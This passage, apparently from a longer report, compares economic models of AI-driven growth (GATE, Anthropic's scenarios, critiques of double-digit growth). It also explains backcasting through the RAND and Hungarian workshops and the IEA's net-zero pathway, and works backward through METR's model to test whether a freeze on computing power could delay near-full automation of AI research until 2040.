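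Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) turns this argument into a model of the world economy. Investment in AI produces effective compute, through chips, chip factories, data centres and research on hardware and software. Effective compute increases the share of tasks AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available for each of them. A production function then combines human and digital labour with capital and, if the user wants, with something that nobody can make more of, such as land. Its labour part has bottlenecks like those in the workshop. Each year's output limits what the economy can spend:

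output = consumption + investment in AI + investment in other capital.

The model solves for the investment path that a benevolent planner would choose to maximise the present value of all future consumption. Building quickly costs extra, so the planner cannot build all the data centres at once.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the model's default settings, world output can grow by more than 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and by more than 30% when it can do 50% to 70%. The same settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

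They therefore added three mechanisms that might slow growth in the model. In the first, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and so invest less in it. In the second, investors see a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. In the third, workers whose tasks AI takes over never find other work, as in the "idle" columns of the workshop table. With all three mechanisms, when AI can do 40% of tasks, growth is still about 12% a year, roughly the fastest rate that East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

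This result is robust to the three frictions, but they leave other drivers of growth in the model unchanged, including the planner's high investment. Under the default settings, the planner invests 25 trillion dollars in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, and the first two frictions together reduce this only to about 15%. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest commitments of the time, was for 500 billion dollars over several years. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they concede that investors may see flaws in the model. A useful further test would replace the planner's choice with the investment rates companies actually plan. If growth then stayed in single digits, the 12% would depend mainly on the planner.

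GATE also doesn't separately model robotics, the slow spread of technology through companies, or market power, and including these could lower the growth it predicts. Including other missing features could raise it. The model leaves out productivity growth outside AI, and it doesn't allow AI software to improve explosively while the economy grows at an ordinary pace. Potlogea and Ho are wary of adding ever more frictions, because at some point the modeller is forcing the result she wants. One safeguard is to add mechanisms that speed up growth as well as ones that slow it.

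### Anthropic's economic scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built their model of the US economy for Anthropic's research institute. It has no planner and no equation for AI progress. The user sets the path of AI directly, and the model calculates output, wages and unemployment up to 2030. To a first approximation, the gain in productivity is

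0.6 × m × d × a,

where 0.6 is labour's share of income, m is the share of labour's tasks that AI affects, d is how often people use AI for those tasks, and a is the gain each time, in logarithms. An a of 0.80 means that AI makes the work about 2.2 times as productive.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects, 2030 (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
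| Gain per use (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| GDP compared with no AI, 2030 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

For the extreme scenario, the formula gives a productivity gain of about 14%, close to the exact 13.4%. GDP rises by more than twice as much as productivity, largely because AI work uses capital and the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would be without AI.

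The extreme scenario's results are closer to GATE's than the two models' reputations suggest. In that scenario, AI affects half of labour's tasks and performs 30% of them, and growth is 15%. GATE with its frictions gives 12% growth when AI can do 40% of tasks. The comparison is loose because one model covers the United States and the other the world, but it suggests that the models differ less in the effect of automation on growth than in its timing. In GATE's default run, growth passes 20% in 2027, while the three Anthropic scenarios hardly diverge before 2028.

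Korinek and colleagues tested two assumptions that the scenarios share. One is how much the capital stock grows when its rental price rises. In the main results, a 1% rise in the rental price increases the stock by 3%. The table shows the extreme scenario with other values for this response.

| Increase in capital for a 1% rise in its price | 1% | 3% | 6% | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI, 2030 | +21% | +32% | +37% | +43% |
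| Average wage compared with no AI | −9% | +10% | +18% | +30% |
| Labour's share of income | 41% | 45% | 47% | 49% |

In every column, GDP rises and labour's share falls from 60%, but the average wage falls in the first column and rises in the others. If capital is scarce, its owners receive most of the gain, and workers lose tasks without getting cheap machines to work with.

The other assumption is how quickly the wages of knowledge workers adjust. In the extreme scenario, if they adjust immediately, these wages are 42% lower than without AI, and 2.6% of knowledge workers are unemployed. If they adjust very slowly, the wages are 3% higher, but 24% of knowledge workers are unemployed. GDP is 29% to 37% higher either way. The result for total output is therefore much more robust than any result about who gains from it.

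Both tests change the numbers but not the equations. In those equations, better ideas never make AI more capable, so research cannot lead to explosive growth. Even in the extreme scenario, AI adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, and Korinek and colleagues regard their research effects as a likely lower bound. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, several economists who reviewed the work raised the same point. Some also thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated changes already visible in the data.

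The model also leaves physical work entirely to people, and the workshop formula gives the long-run limit this puts on output. Knowledge work makes up about 62% of employment in the model, so people keep at least 38% of labour's tasks. Suppose AI makes all knowledge work practically free, capital is unlimited, and every displaced worker finds a job in the remaining occupations. With ρ at −1, output per worker rises to at most 0.376^(−2), or about seven times its level without AI. With GATE's ρ of −0.65, the limit is about twelve times. Growth of 15% a year would reach the sevenfold limit in about 14 years. An economy without capable robots could therefore grow extraordinarily fast for a decade, but automation alone could not sustain that growth.

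### Assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI capabilities to keep growing explosively but think that economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. They recommend thinking about the size of the economy before its growth rate. Doubling the economy in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year, and making it ten times as large in that time requires 16.6%. They have also bet that growth in US GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

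They don't dispute the mathematics. An undergraduate growth model with innocent-looking numbers can explode once capital replaces labour, because labour then no longer limits growth. Their objection is that such models make five assumptions, all of which have to hold:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- The extra output finds buyers, and firms invest to produce it.
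- No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

The extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues suggests that the list is too strict, at least for a short burst of growth. Growth reaches 15% in that scenario even though AI does no physical work and research contributes almost nothing. But they set the gain per use at 0.80 by hand, and they note that it can include the effects of AI improving itself. The scenario may therefore include the assumption about research through this input, even though no equation represents it.

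The spending assumption concerns bottlenecks. If the workshop bought its tasks at competitive prices, the four that AI took over would account for 40% of spending at first. Their share would fall to 25% after AI doubled the amount of those tasks done, and to less than 0.1% after a thousandfold increase. Further progress on those tasks would then add almost nothing to output. With ρ above 0, their share would grow instead. Moll and Imas list several reasons to expect bottlenecks, including messy jobs, scarce physical inputs, and services that people want from other people.

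Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, study such weak links using the history of US productivity. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that their results include output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers are preliminary. Charles Jones is also one of the economists behind Anthropic's scenarios, in which AI raises GDP by between 1.6% and 32% by 2030. The same economist's models can give very different results, depending on the question and the assumed path of AI.

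Neither GATE nor Anthropic's model includes a way for weak demand to reduce output. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* adds this mechanism, in which people who lose their jobs to automation spend less. It concludes that the economy would shrink only under conditions that are probably too extreme to be realistic, but that weaker demand could push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts, possibly below double digits.

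The third assumption also depends on investment, and therefore on saving. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* reports on a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which the gap between the two rates comes from a single assumption about how household saving responds to automation. GATE's planner saves whatever is best for consumption in the long run, so varying its AI parameters would not reveal this dependence.

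Over longer periods, the models probably differ most in how they treat physical work. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that machines do all of it and that technology doesn't otherwise improve. It uses government tables of what each US industry buys from the others to calculate how quickly an automated economy could reproduce its own factories and equipment. If production concentrates on the industries most important to that process, the economy could double in about a year. The sevenfold limit doesn't apply, because people no longer do any of the tasks that held output back.

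## Working backward from a chosen future with a group of people

Backcasting starts from a chosen outcome and works backward to find a path to it, whereas the methods described so far work forward from assumptions. It came out of the energy debates of the 1970s, when most forecasts extrapolated from past trends and so predicted fast-growing energy use, supplied by large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants. The American analyst Amory Lovins instead started from a future society that used little energy and got it from renewable sources, then looked for a way to get there.

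John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, coined the term "backcasting" and set out the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982). In *Futures under glass* (1990), he proposed using it for environmental and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead. His definition, quoted in The Cynefin Co's *Backcasting* (2012), includes finding out whether the chosen future is physically feasible and what policies would be needed to reach it. He wanted to compare how feasible different futures are and what each would mean for society and the environment, not to produce a blueprint.

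In 1996 the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg described the problems that suit backcasting better than forecasting. They are complex and persistent, they call for major change, and existing trends are part of the problem. Some of the harm falls on people who have no say in the decisions, and there is enough time for radically different options to develop. A forecast that extends existing trends is unlikely to lead to a solution that breaks with them. Höjer and Mattsson later suggested forecasting first, then backcasting if the forecast misses the goal.

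AI fits most of this description, but there may not be enough time. In METR's central case, AI does 99% of AI research by the end of 2032, and a new law or institution can easily take several years to put in place.

Analysts wrote the early backcasts for governments. In the 1990s a Dutch government programme on sustainable technology brought in companies, researchers and public interest groups, partly because they would have to put the results into practice. The two AI exercises below belong to this participatory tradition.

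### The steps

*Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014) compares five versions of the method, with four to seven steps each. Most begin with the goal and the present situation, and they differ more in the later steps. The five steps here combine that common core with a forward check. An invented example shows how they work.

The group first defines the end state in terms that an outsider could check. "Safe AI by 2030" is too vague, because people could keep disagreeing about whether it had happened. The group could instead choose "Independent testers examine every advanced AI model released in 2030 before its release", as long as it also defines what counts as an advanced model.

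Next the group describes the present. Suppose that at the start of 2027 there are ten experienced testers, companies release 40 advanced models a year, and a team of five needs three months to test each one. Some versions of the method specify the details of the chosen future only after this step, because doing so is hard without knowing the current system.

The third step is to ask what has to be in place just before the goal, and to repeat the question back to today. Testing 40 models a year takes ten teams working all year, or 50 testers. If training takes two years and an experienced tester can teach two people at a time, the number of testers triples every two years, from ten to 30 to 90. Having 50 by the start of 2030 takes two rounds of training, the first of which should have begun at the start of 2026. The group has found that training is a hidden constraint, and the goal is out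 of reach unless training gets faster or classes get bigger. With four trainees for each teacher, there would be 50 testers by the start of 2029.

For each of these conditions, the group then lists what could prevent it and who could address that obstacle. For example, AI companies might hire the new testers away, and a government could respond by paying testers more.

Finally, the group goes through the chain forward and checks whether each state would produce the next, because the conditions it found by working backward are necessary for the goal but may not be enough to reach it. Companies could still refuse to let the 50 testers in, so the plan also needs a law or an agreement on access. If all ten experienced testers spend 2027 and 2028 teaching, nobody will do any testing in those years.

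### A workshop that added history

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington on 12 June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had ties to one of the organisers.

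The organisers supplied two futures set in 2045. In *Rising Choir*, an AI tool gathers the opinions of billions of people so they can govern themselves directly, robots do more than 95% of daily tasks, and the world economy has grown twentyfold. In *The Singularis*, people with AI enhancements live in harmony with people without them, and everyone works about ten hours a week.

The participants split into two groups, one for each future. Each group imagined it had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how its future came about, including the key actions of 2025 to 2030 and the surprises along the way. A journalist then interviewed a spokesperson for each group as if for a news story. Over lunch, staff of the Long Run Institute presented three historical cases: machines that displaced workers, the booms and crashes around technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late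 nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The groups spent the afternoon revising their accounts.

In the morning the Rising Choir group mostly disputed its scenario, including the twentyfold growth. They had good reason to question the growth, which would have to average 16% a year for 20 years from 2025, slightly more than Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches in its final year. The other group did find a route to its future, in which patients with chronic illnesses demand AI enhancements as treatment, regulators approve them, and the treatments gradually go beyond restoring health. In the afternoon the first group discussed how twentieth-century institutions might have to change, and the second discussed the shortage of AI expertise in government. The closing discussion dealt mainly with monopolies, research funding and international cooperation.

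Lempert and colleagues think the historical cases broadened the discussion. That is plausible, but the afternoon was also each group's second attempt at the same task, and people often get past their first objections with time. Every group received the cases, and the organisers did not formally evaluate their effect. They suggest surveying participants before and after future workshops, and comparing them with groups that receive no historical cases.

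The workshop did not complete its backcast. Its policy conclusions are broad themes, such as balancing innovation against the public good, without dates or any test of whether either future requires them. In the Rising Choir future, regulation and technical limits have prevented artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. Preventing it until 2045 could be the hardest part of the path, but the published discussion does not cover how anyone did so.

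### A panel that drew a map

An expert panel on "AI for good" met in Hungary in summer 2022 and looked ahead to 2060. Its members came from business, universities and civil society. On the first of two workshop days, they worked in groups whose membership kept changing and wrote short headlines from an ideal future. The researchers combined the headlines into one vision, which the participants then revised. On the second day, the participants set goals for 2060 in four areas and chose steps towards them for 2050, 2040 and 2025.

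The researchers then turned the participants' arguments into a systems map, a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. Individual well-being had ten incoming arrows, and the participants seem to have treated it as the purpose of the system. Ecological sustainability, social justice, social well-being and social resilience had at least four each. The preconditions, which had only outgoing arrows, included respect for the planet's limits, human oversight of how AI develops, open-source technology, public participation in decisions, and rewards for socially useful activity beyond paid work.

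A map like this shows the assumptions a vision depends on, which are easy to miss in a list of steps. But its arrows don't specify amounts or delays, so it cannot show whether the steps for 2040 would come in time for the goals of 2060. The number of arrows also depends on how finely the researchers divided the elements.

A precondition on the map may not be necessary either. The Hungarian panel thought real resilience and shared power required decentralised ownership of AI, but RAND's staff wrote The Singularis to be a good future with less decentralisation. The panel may have been describing the future its members preferred, and a different panel might have drawn a different map. All the participants were white, and all but one were men. They hardly discussed human enhancement, which is central to The Singularis. They also never mentioned EU regulation, although all of them were European.

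### What numbers add

Damsø and colleagues give an example of a quantitative backcast. Their goal was for the Danish region of Zealand to run entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050. They estimated that the region could supply 129 petajoules a year by then, while demand would grow from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 187 if nothing changed. Efficiency measures could reduce demand in 2050 to 75 petajoules. The goal therefore requires at least 58 of the 112 petajoules of possible savings, or about half, and more after counting the energy lost in conversion. Without these figures, the backcast could have listed efficiency as a helpful measure but not shown that the goal depends on it.

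The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments from Paris, did this for the whole world in its 2021 report *Net Zero by 2050*. The target was an energy sector with no net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, and the report contains more than 400 milestones on the way there. The IEA's *Pathway to critical and formidable goal of net-zero emissions by 2050* gives some of the main ones:

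| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 2021 | No investment in new fossil fuel supply projects |
| 2030 | The world adds 630 gigawatts of solar and 390 gigawatts of wind power a year, four times the 2020 record |
| 2035 | No sales of new cars with combustion engines |
| 2040 | Net-zero emissions from electricity worldwide |

The milestone for cars shows how a distant target leads to an earlier deadline. If a car lasts about 15 years, one sold in 2035 is still on the road in 2050. Carmakers also cannot switch all their production in a single year, and *Net Zero by 2050* (McGlade and Goodson, 2021) includes an intermediate step of electric cars making up 60% of sales by 2030.

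Readers can also check the numbers against one another. In 2050 the world economy is more than twice as large as in 2021 but uses 8% less energy, so energy use per unit of output has to fall by more than half. In the pathway, efficiency improves fastest before 2030, by 4% a year, which is about three times the average of the previous two decades. After that, 2% to 3% a year would be enough to reach the 2050 figures.

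The backcast also relies on technologies that were still at the demonstration or prototype stage in 2021 for almost half of the emission reductions in 2050. A government that agreed to every deployment target but neglected research would therefore miss the goal.

The milestones are necessary only on this path. Fatih Birol, the agency's director, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Back to the future* (2021) that the IEA does not claim this path is the only one. A country that builds less solar power might make up for it with nuclear power. A roadmap describes one combination that meets the target, while a modeller with a full set of equations can solve for all of them.

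Dated milestones let analysts measure how far policy falls short. According to Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026), the latest version of the scenario has electricity's share of final energy use rising from 23% in 2025 to 35% in 2035. Under governments' stated policies, the share reaches 29%, rising by half as much as the scenario requires.

A backcast also goes out of date as the present changes. The IEA's 2021 pathway was meant to give an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that by November 2025 the agency had concluded that paths with only a small overshoot had "slipped out of reach". In the IEA's *Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE)*, warming now peaks just below 1.7 °C and returns below 1.5 °C by 2100. The target year for net zero is still 2050, but the climate goal is weaker. Anyone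 who updates a backcast should say which parts of the goal have changed, because an unchanged target year can hide changes in the rest.

The Cynefin Co points out that scientists and engineers can judge objectively whether the steps in an energy plan are feasible, even when political support is uncertain. Feasibility is harder to judge for AI because, although a group can count chips, power stations and trained testers, there is no agreed unit for measuring how trustworthy an AI system is.

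### Common faults

| Fault | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is vague | Participants disagree about whether a described world meets it | Write a test that an outsider could apply on a stated date |
| Steps are helpful but not necessary | Someone can describe reaching the goal without them | Remove each step in turn and look for another route |
| Steps have no dates or quantities | Nobody can tell whether the plan is behind schedule | Give each step an amount and a latest possible date, even if rough |
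| Participants share one view of what is desirable | They debate how to reach the goal but never the goal itself | Invite people who would lose from it, or run a second group with another goal |

Schroeder, who has run such exercises at conferences, reports in *Backcasting* that groups disagree about what success means, use the same words for different things and skip steps. A written test for whether the goal has been met helps with the first two problems. Asking what would happen between each pair of neighbouring steps helps with the third.

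A goal can also be too specific if it includes a method of reaching it. In *Walking together by asking questions*, Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg (2026) give the example of an energy plan in which switching from oil to biofuels is one way to reach the goal of ending fossil carbon emissions. A group that treats the switch itself as the goal will find that biofuels are necessary only because it wrote them into the goal.

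The second fault is probably the hardest to avoid, because a helpful step feels like progress. When Schroeder tried to work back from a world that had defeated semi-authoritarian government, he found no single necessary sequence of changes. In such a case, the group can record that at least one of the alternatives must happen. If the list is long, this condition is weak, and the group should not present any single item as essential.

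Rough numbers are usually enough to fix the third fault. In the testers example, training would have to start in 2026 with either 35 or 85 testers. Dates without quantities, like the Hungarian panel's, are less useful for this.

New Zealand's DPMC, the department that supports the prime minister, warns in its guide to backcasting that people can be too optimistic even when they work backward. It also recommends exploring a range of possible futures in a separate exercise first, since backcasting does little to encourage new ideas. That exercise is a good time to bring in people who disagree about what they want, because backcasting gives them few chances to object once the group has settled on a goal.

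### Who chooses the goal

One objection to backcasting is that choosing the goal is political, so the analysis only lends authority to somebody's preference. The International Energy Agency has faced this objection since 2009, when Fatih Birol designed an earlier climate scenario and critics asked whether the agency should stick to oil security.

The dispute sharpened in February 2026, when the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, urged the agency to drop its work on climate, which he called "political stuff". The Straits Times' *US energy chief says International Energy Agency must drop focus on climate* reports that Birol described the agency as data-driven and non-political. A day later Wright gave it about a year to abandon net zero or lose the United States as a member, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US threatens to leave IEA if net zero focus remains* (2026). Offshore Engineer's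 *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026) reports that in September he again raised the possibility of leaving.

Birol's reply does not answer the objection, because no data can establish that the world ought to reach net zero by 2050. Sophie Hermans, the Dutch minister who chaired the February meeting, gave a better reply when she argued that governments need all the scenarios, including net zero, to know the consequences of the choices they make or fail to make. On this view, the method's advantage is that it states the goal openly. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) explains that two of its main scenarios set starting conditions and examine where they lead, while the third maps a path to chosen goals, and that none is a forecast. A government that rejects net zero can still use the third to find out what reaching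 that goal would cost.

Wright also put the chance of reaching net zero at 0.0%. Even if he is right, a low probability does not refute a backcast, which only describes what success would require. It would be a much stronger objection to show that the backcast includes a step nobody could carry out.

Stating the goal still leaves some political choices hidden. Damsø and colleagues ruled out imported biomass because growing it elsewhere could damage land, which is partly why Zealand's supply stops at 129 petajoules. Someone who accepted imports could reach the same goal while saving less energy. The organisers of the RAND workshop chose both futures, and they now recommend that participants write their own. Saglietti and colleagues discuss who is supposed to bring about the change and for whose benefit, which backcasts often leave implicit. A published backcast should therefore name the people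 who set the goal and list the restrictions they placed on how to reach it.

Lempert and colleagues expect people to disagree about the ideal future with AI, but suggest that some near-term policies may be compatible with many such futures. For example, people who want AI to advance quickly and people who want it to slow down could each work backward from their own goal and both find that they need more testers by 2030.

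## Solving a model backward from a target date

An analyst with a set of equations can work backward exactly from a goal. She fixes the output, solves for all the inputs that produce it, and compares them with what somebody could control. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem.

Suppose a saver has 10,000 euros and wants 20,000 in three years, with a deposit at the end of each year. She has to deposit at least 2,672 euros a year at 5% interest, and at least 3,200 at 1%. Every interest rate has its own minimum deposit, so the answer is a region of combinations of interest rate and deposit. The edge of that region, the line of minimum deposits, is called the feasibility boundary. A single target can't determine two unknowns, let alone the eight in METR's model.

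The saver controls the deposit but not the interest rate. If the rate could be anywhere from 1% to 5%, a deposit of 3,200 euros reaches the target in every case, while a deposit of 2,672 euros reaches it only if the rate is 5%.

If she can save at most 2,500 euros a year, no rate in the range is high enough, so the region is empty. An empty region means the goal can't be reached within the ranges and equations tested, and the analyst should then ask which restrictions could be relaxed. Here, adding a fourth year is enough to reach the goal, even at 1%.

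Most scenario models are too complicated to solve with algebra. The analyst can instead run a Monte Carlo simulation and keep the runs that meet the goal. If few runs do, she can randomly draw values for the parameters nobody controls and, for each draw, use bisection to find the limit on the controllable parameter.

### Keeping automation below 99% until 2040

Suppose the goal is to delay 99% automation of AI research until January 2040 or later. A negotiated delay is central to the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, but this example illustrates the method and is not policy advice.

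In METR's model, automation depends only on the level of effective compute. Going from 37.5% in January 2026 to 99% takes 5.11 logits, and each logit takes 1/v natural-log units of effective compute. (One unit is growth by a factor of about 2.7.) Dividing the gap by 14 years gives the highest average growth that still meets the goal:

| 1/v | Gap in effective compute | Highest average growth |
|---|---|---|
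| 1.5 | 7.7 units | 1.7x a year |
| 2.85 | 14.6 units | 2.8x a year |
| 4.2 | 21.4 units | 4.6x a year |

The current trend is growth of 13x a year, so growth has to fall a long way even if automation is slow. Nobody can choose the value of 1/v, so a planner who wants to meet the target across METR's whole range has to plan for growth of 1.7x a year.

Computing power is the easier part of effective compute to control, because governments can count chips and data centres, while a better training method may be a few lines of code. The obvious way to meet the goal is therefore to limit computing power, most simply by freezing it.

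### Freezing computing power

If computing power stays at its January 2026 level but software keeps improving 5x a year (1.61 units), AI reaches 99% automation after 4.8, 9.0 or 13.3 years for the three values of 1/v. All of these are before January 2040, so the freeze doesn't delay the milestone long enough in any case in the table. It does so only in a small part of METR's ranges. For example, the milestone takes 14.9 years if automation starts at 25% and 1/v is 4.2.

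But a constant 5x contradicts METR's own equation, in which software improves more slowly when its inputs stop growing. If computing power and staff are both constant, and automation gives no help, then after t years software has gained

ln(1 + β × g × t) / β units,

where g is the starting growth rate of 1.61 and β is the strength of diminishing returns. With β at 0.65, the middle of METR's range, software gains about 4.2 units in 14 years. That is far short of the 14.6 needed at the central value of 1/v. Software growth falls from 5x a year to about 2.2x after the first year. Adding automation's help raises the total to only 4.4 units, and in January 2040 AI does about 74% of AI research. The freeze succeeds.

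The table shows how long the milestone takes under the freeze when automation does help. The exponent on labour, α, is 0.21.

| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/v = 1.5 | 11 years | 72 years |
| 1/v = 2.85 | 86 years | About 5,800 years |

The longest of these times shows how far the central case is from the boundary, though it is not a serious prediction. The freeze fails only in the top left cell, where AI reaches 99% automation in early 2037. It fails there because of the feedback from automation, without which the milestone would take 18.5 years.

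Bisection finds the boundary between the parameter values where the freeze succeeds and those where it fails. With 1/v at 1.5, the freeze succeeds if β is above about 0.35. With β at 0.3, it succeeds if 1/v is above about 1.65. The freeze fails over a larger range of values if labour counts for more and automation starts higher. With α at 0.35 and automation starting at 50%, the most adverse values in METR's ranges, β has to be above about 0.48 for the freeze to succeed when 1/v is 1.5.

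An analyst who solves for the growth of computing power, instead of testing a freeze, finds that the goal often allows some growth. These are the limits with staff constant:

| 1/v | If software improves 5x a year regardless | With METR's software equation and β = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.35x a year | 1.1x a year |
| 2.85 | 0.57x a year | 1.5x a year |
| 4.2 | 0.93x a year | 1.9x a year |

In the middle column, computing power has to shrink every year, by 65% a year in the first row. If shrinking is ruled out, no feasible values remain in that column. In the right-hand column, computing power can keep growing, but more slowly than the 2.6x a year that METR assumes. Letting the number of researchers grow as METR expects lowers the central limit on growth only from 1.5x to about 1.4x a year.

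The freeze therefore works only if software progress slows when computing power stops growing. Someone who lists "freeze the chips" as a step towards the goal has assumed this, perhaps without noticing.

### The latest date for a freeze

Each year of growth at the trend closes about 2.6 units of the gap, or a third of it if 1/v is 1.5. With 1/v at 1.5 and β at 0.65, a freeze in January 2026 would delay 99% automation until almost the end of the century, while a freeze in January 2027 would delay it only until about 2043.

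Repeating the calculation for later start dates gives a deadline for beginning the freeze. Assuming effective compute follows the central path until the freeze begins, the deadline is early 2027 for a 1/v of 1.5 and about the end of 2030 for a 1/v of 2.85. In the second case, AI would already be doing about 97% of AI research when the freeze began. Most of the remaining wait would then come from automating the last few per cent, and there is no data for that part of the automation curve.

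### How much software progress depends on computing power

Researchers can measure how fast software improves, but explaining why is much harder. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of AI capability. They then compared models that share a training recipe but differ in size, to estimate how much capability a larger training run adds. They attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year, close to METR's estimate of 5. The plausible range is 1 to 50, largely because the comparison uses three families of Llama models for which the estimates differ widely.

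On the same scale, the best models have gained about 0.55 points a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 points a year. Their calculation holds only the size of the final training run fixed. Companies found those algorithms by running experiments on a growing stock of chips, and the estimate does not cover what they would have found without that growth. It therefore does not establish that more than half of AI progress would continue during a freeze.

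METR's equation gives a rough way to get from the measured pace to β. Software can improve at a steady rate only if growth in the inputs exactly offsets diminishing returns:

β × growth of software = α × growth of researchers + ζ × growth of computing power,

with every growth rate in natural-log units. If researchers double each year, computing power grows 2.6x, α is 0.21 and ζ is 0.69, the right-hand side is about 0.80. Dividing by the growth of software gives β:

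| Growth of software | Basis in Ho and colleagues | Implied β | Gain in 14 years of freeze, without automation's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | Llama 2 | 0.58 | 4.3 units |
| 6x a year | Central estimate | 0.45 | 5.6 units |
| 20x a year | Llama 3.1 | 0.27 | 9.3 units |

Only the last row passes the smallest gap of 7.7 units. Even there, the milestone would take more than 30 years with 1/v at 2.85 and automation's help included. Ho and colleagues are also more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 estimate than of the others. So the wide uncertainty about the pace of software progress matters to the freeze mainly if automation is fast. The weak point of this calculation is ζ, which assumes the point in dispute, that computing power accounts for most of the growth in research inputs.

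*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further and makes computing power for experiments the only input to better algorithms. In their model, halving the growth of computing power eventually halves the growth of time horizons. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, the forecast date for AI with a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

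Their evidence supports the model's link from effective compute to time horizons, but not its link from experiments to algorithms. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, time horizons rise with training compute along a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales. They also state that the model excludes a software-only take-off by assumption. Under a freeze, their equation for algorithms reduces to the formula above, with no contribution from automation. With METR's numbers, the freeze would succeed across all of METR's ranges, though by only about four months under the least favorable combination of values.

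#### Can more researchers replace more chips?

If AI researchers become plentiful while chips stay fixed, the answer depends on how far one can replace the other. Careful design might get more out of each experiment, or every idea might eventually need a large test. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. This elasticity is 0 when two inputs are needed in fixed proportion and above 1 when each can readily replace the other. METR's equation implies a value of exactly 1.

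Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from two ways of measuring computing power. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted all the computing power used for research, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they counted the experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies bought more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages.

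The second count fits the intuition that methods have to work on large models, but its data are weaker. Whitfill and Wu had no record of each company's research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute every year, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

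Under the freeze, automation would not help if inputs were used in fixed proportions, as in the model with experiments as the only input. At the opposite extreme, labour would carry the full weight of research, raising α from 0.21 to 0.9. With β at 0.3 and 1/v at 1.5, AI would then reach 99% automation in about three years instead of 11. With β and 1/v in the middle of METR's ranges, it would still take more than 500 years. So within METR's model, substitution makes a large difference near the boundary but very little in the centre.

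That reassurance comes from the structure of METR's model, in which automation multiplies the labour on each remaining task by at most a hundred before the milestone. Under a freeze, software growth could speed up indefinitely only if α × v exceeded β. The highest α × v in METR's ranges is 0.23 and the lowest β is 0.3, so no values in those ranges meet this condition.

In Tadepalli's model, by contrast, more efficient software lets the same chips do the work of ever more AI researchers, which is why progress accelerates in about half of his runs. The share is 0% among the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. His central estimate for the returns to efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and any value above 1 allows acceleration. He notes that the model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, so it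 probably overstates the chance of acceleration under a freeze if those experiments are essential. The runs also don't give dates, and an acceleration that begins after 2040 would not break the target.

#### What past innovations needed

Another approach is to look at individual discoveries. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. He estimated the computation behind each from the original papers. About half would have been possible with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2 (2019), or with only eight modern H100 chips. A freeze at the 2026 level would leave companies with far more computation than that.

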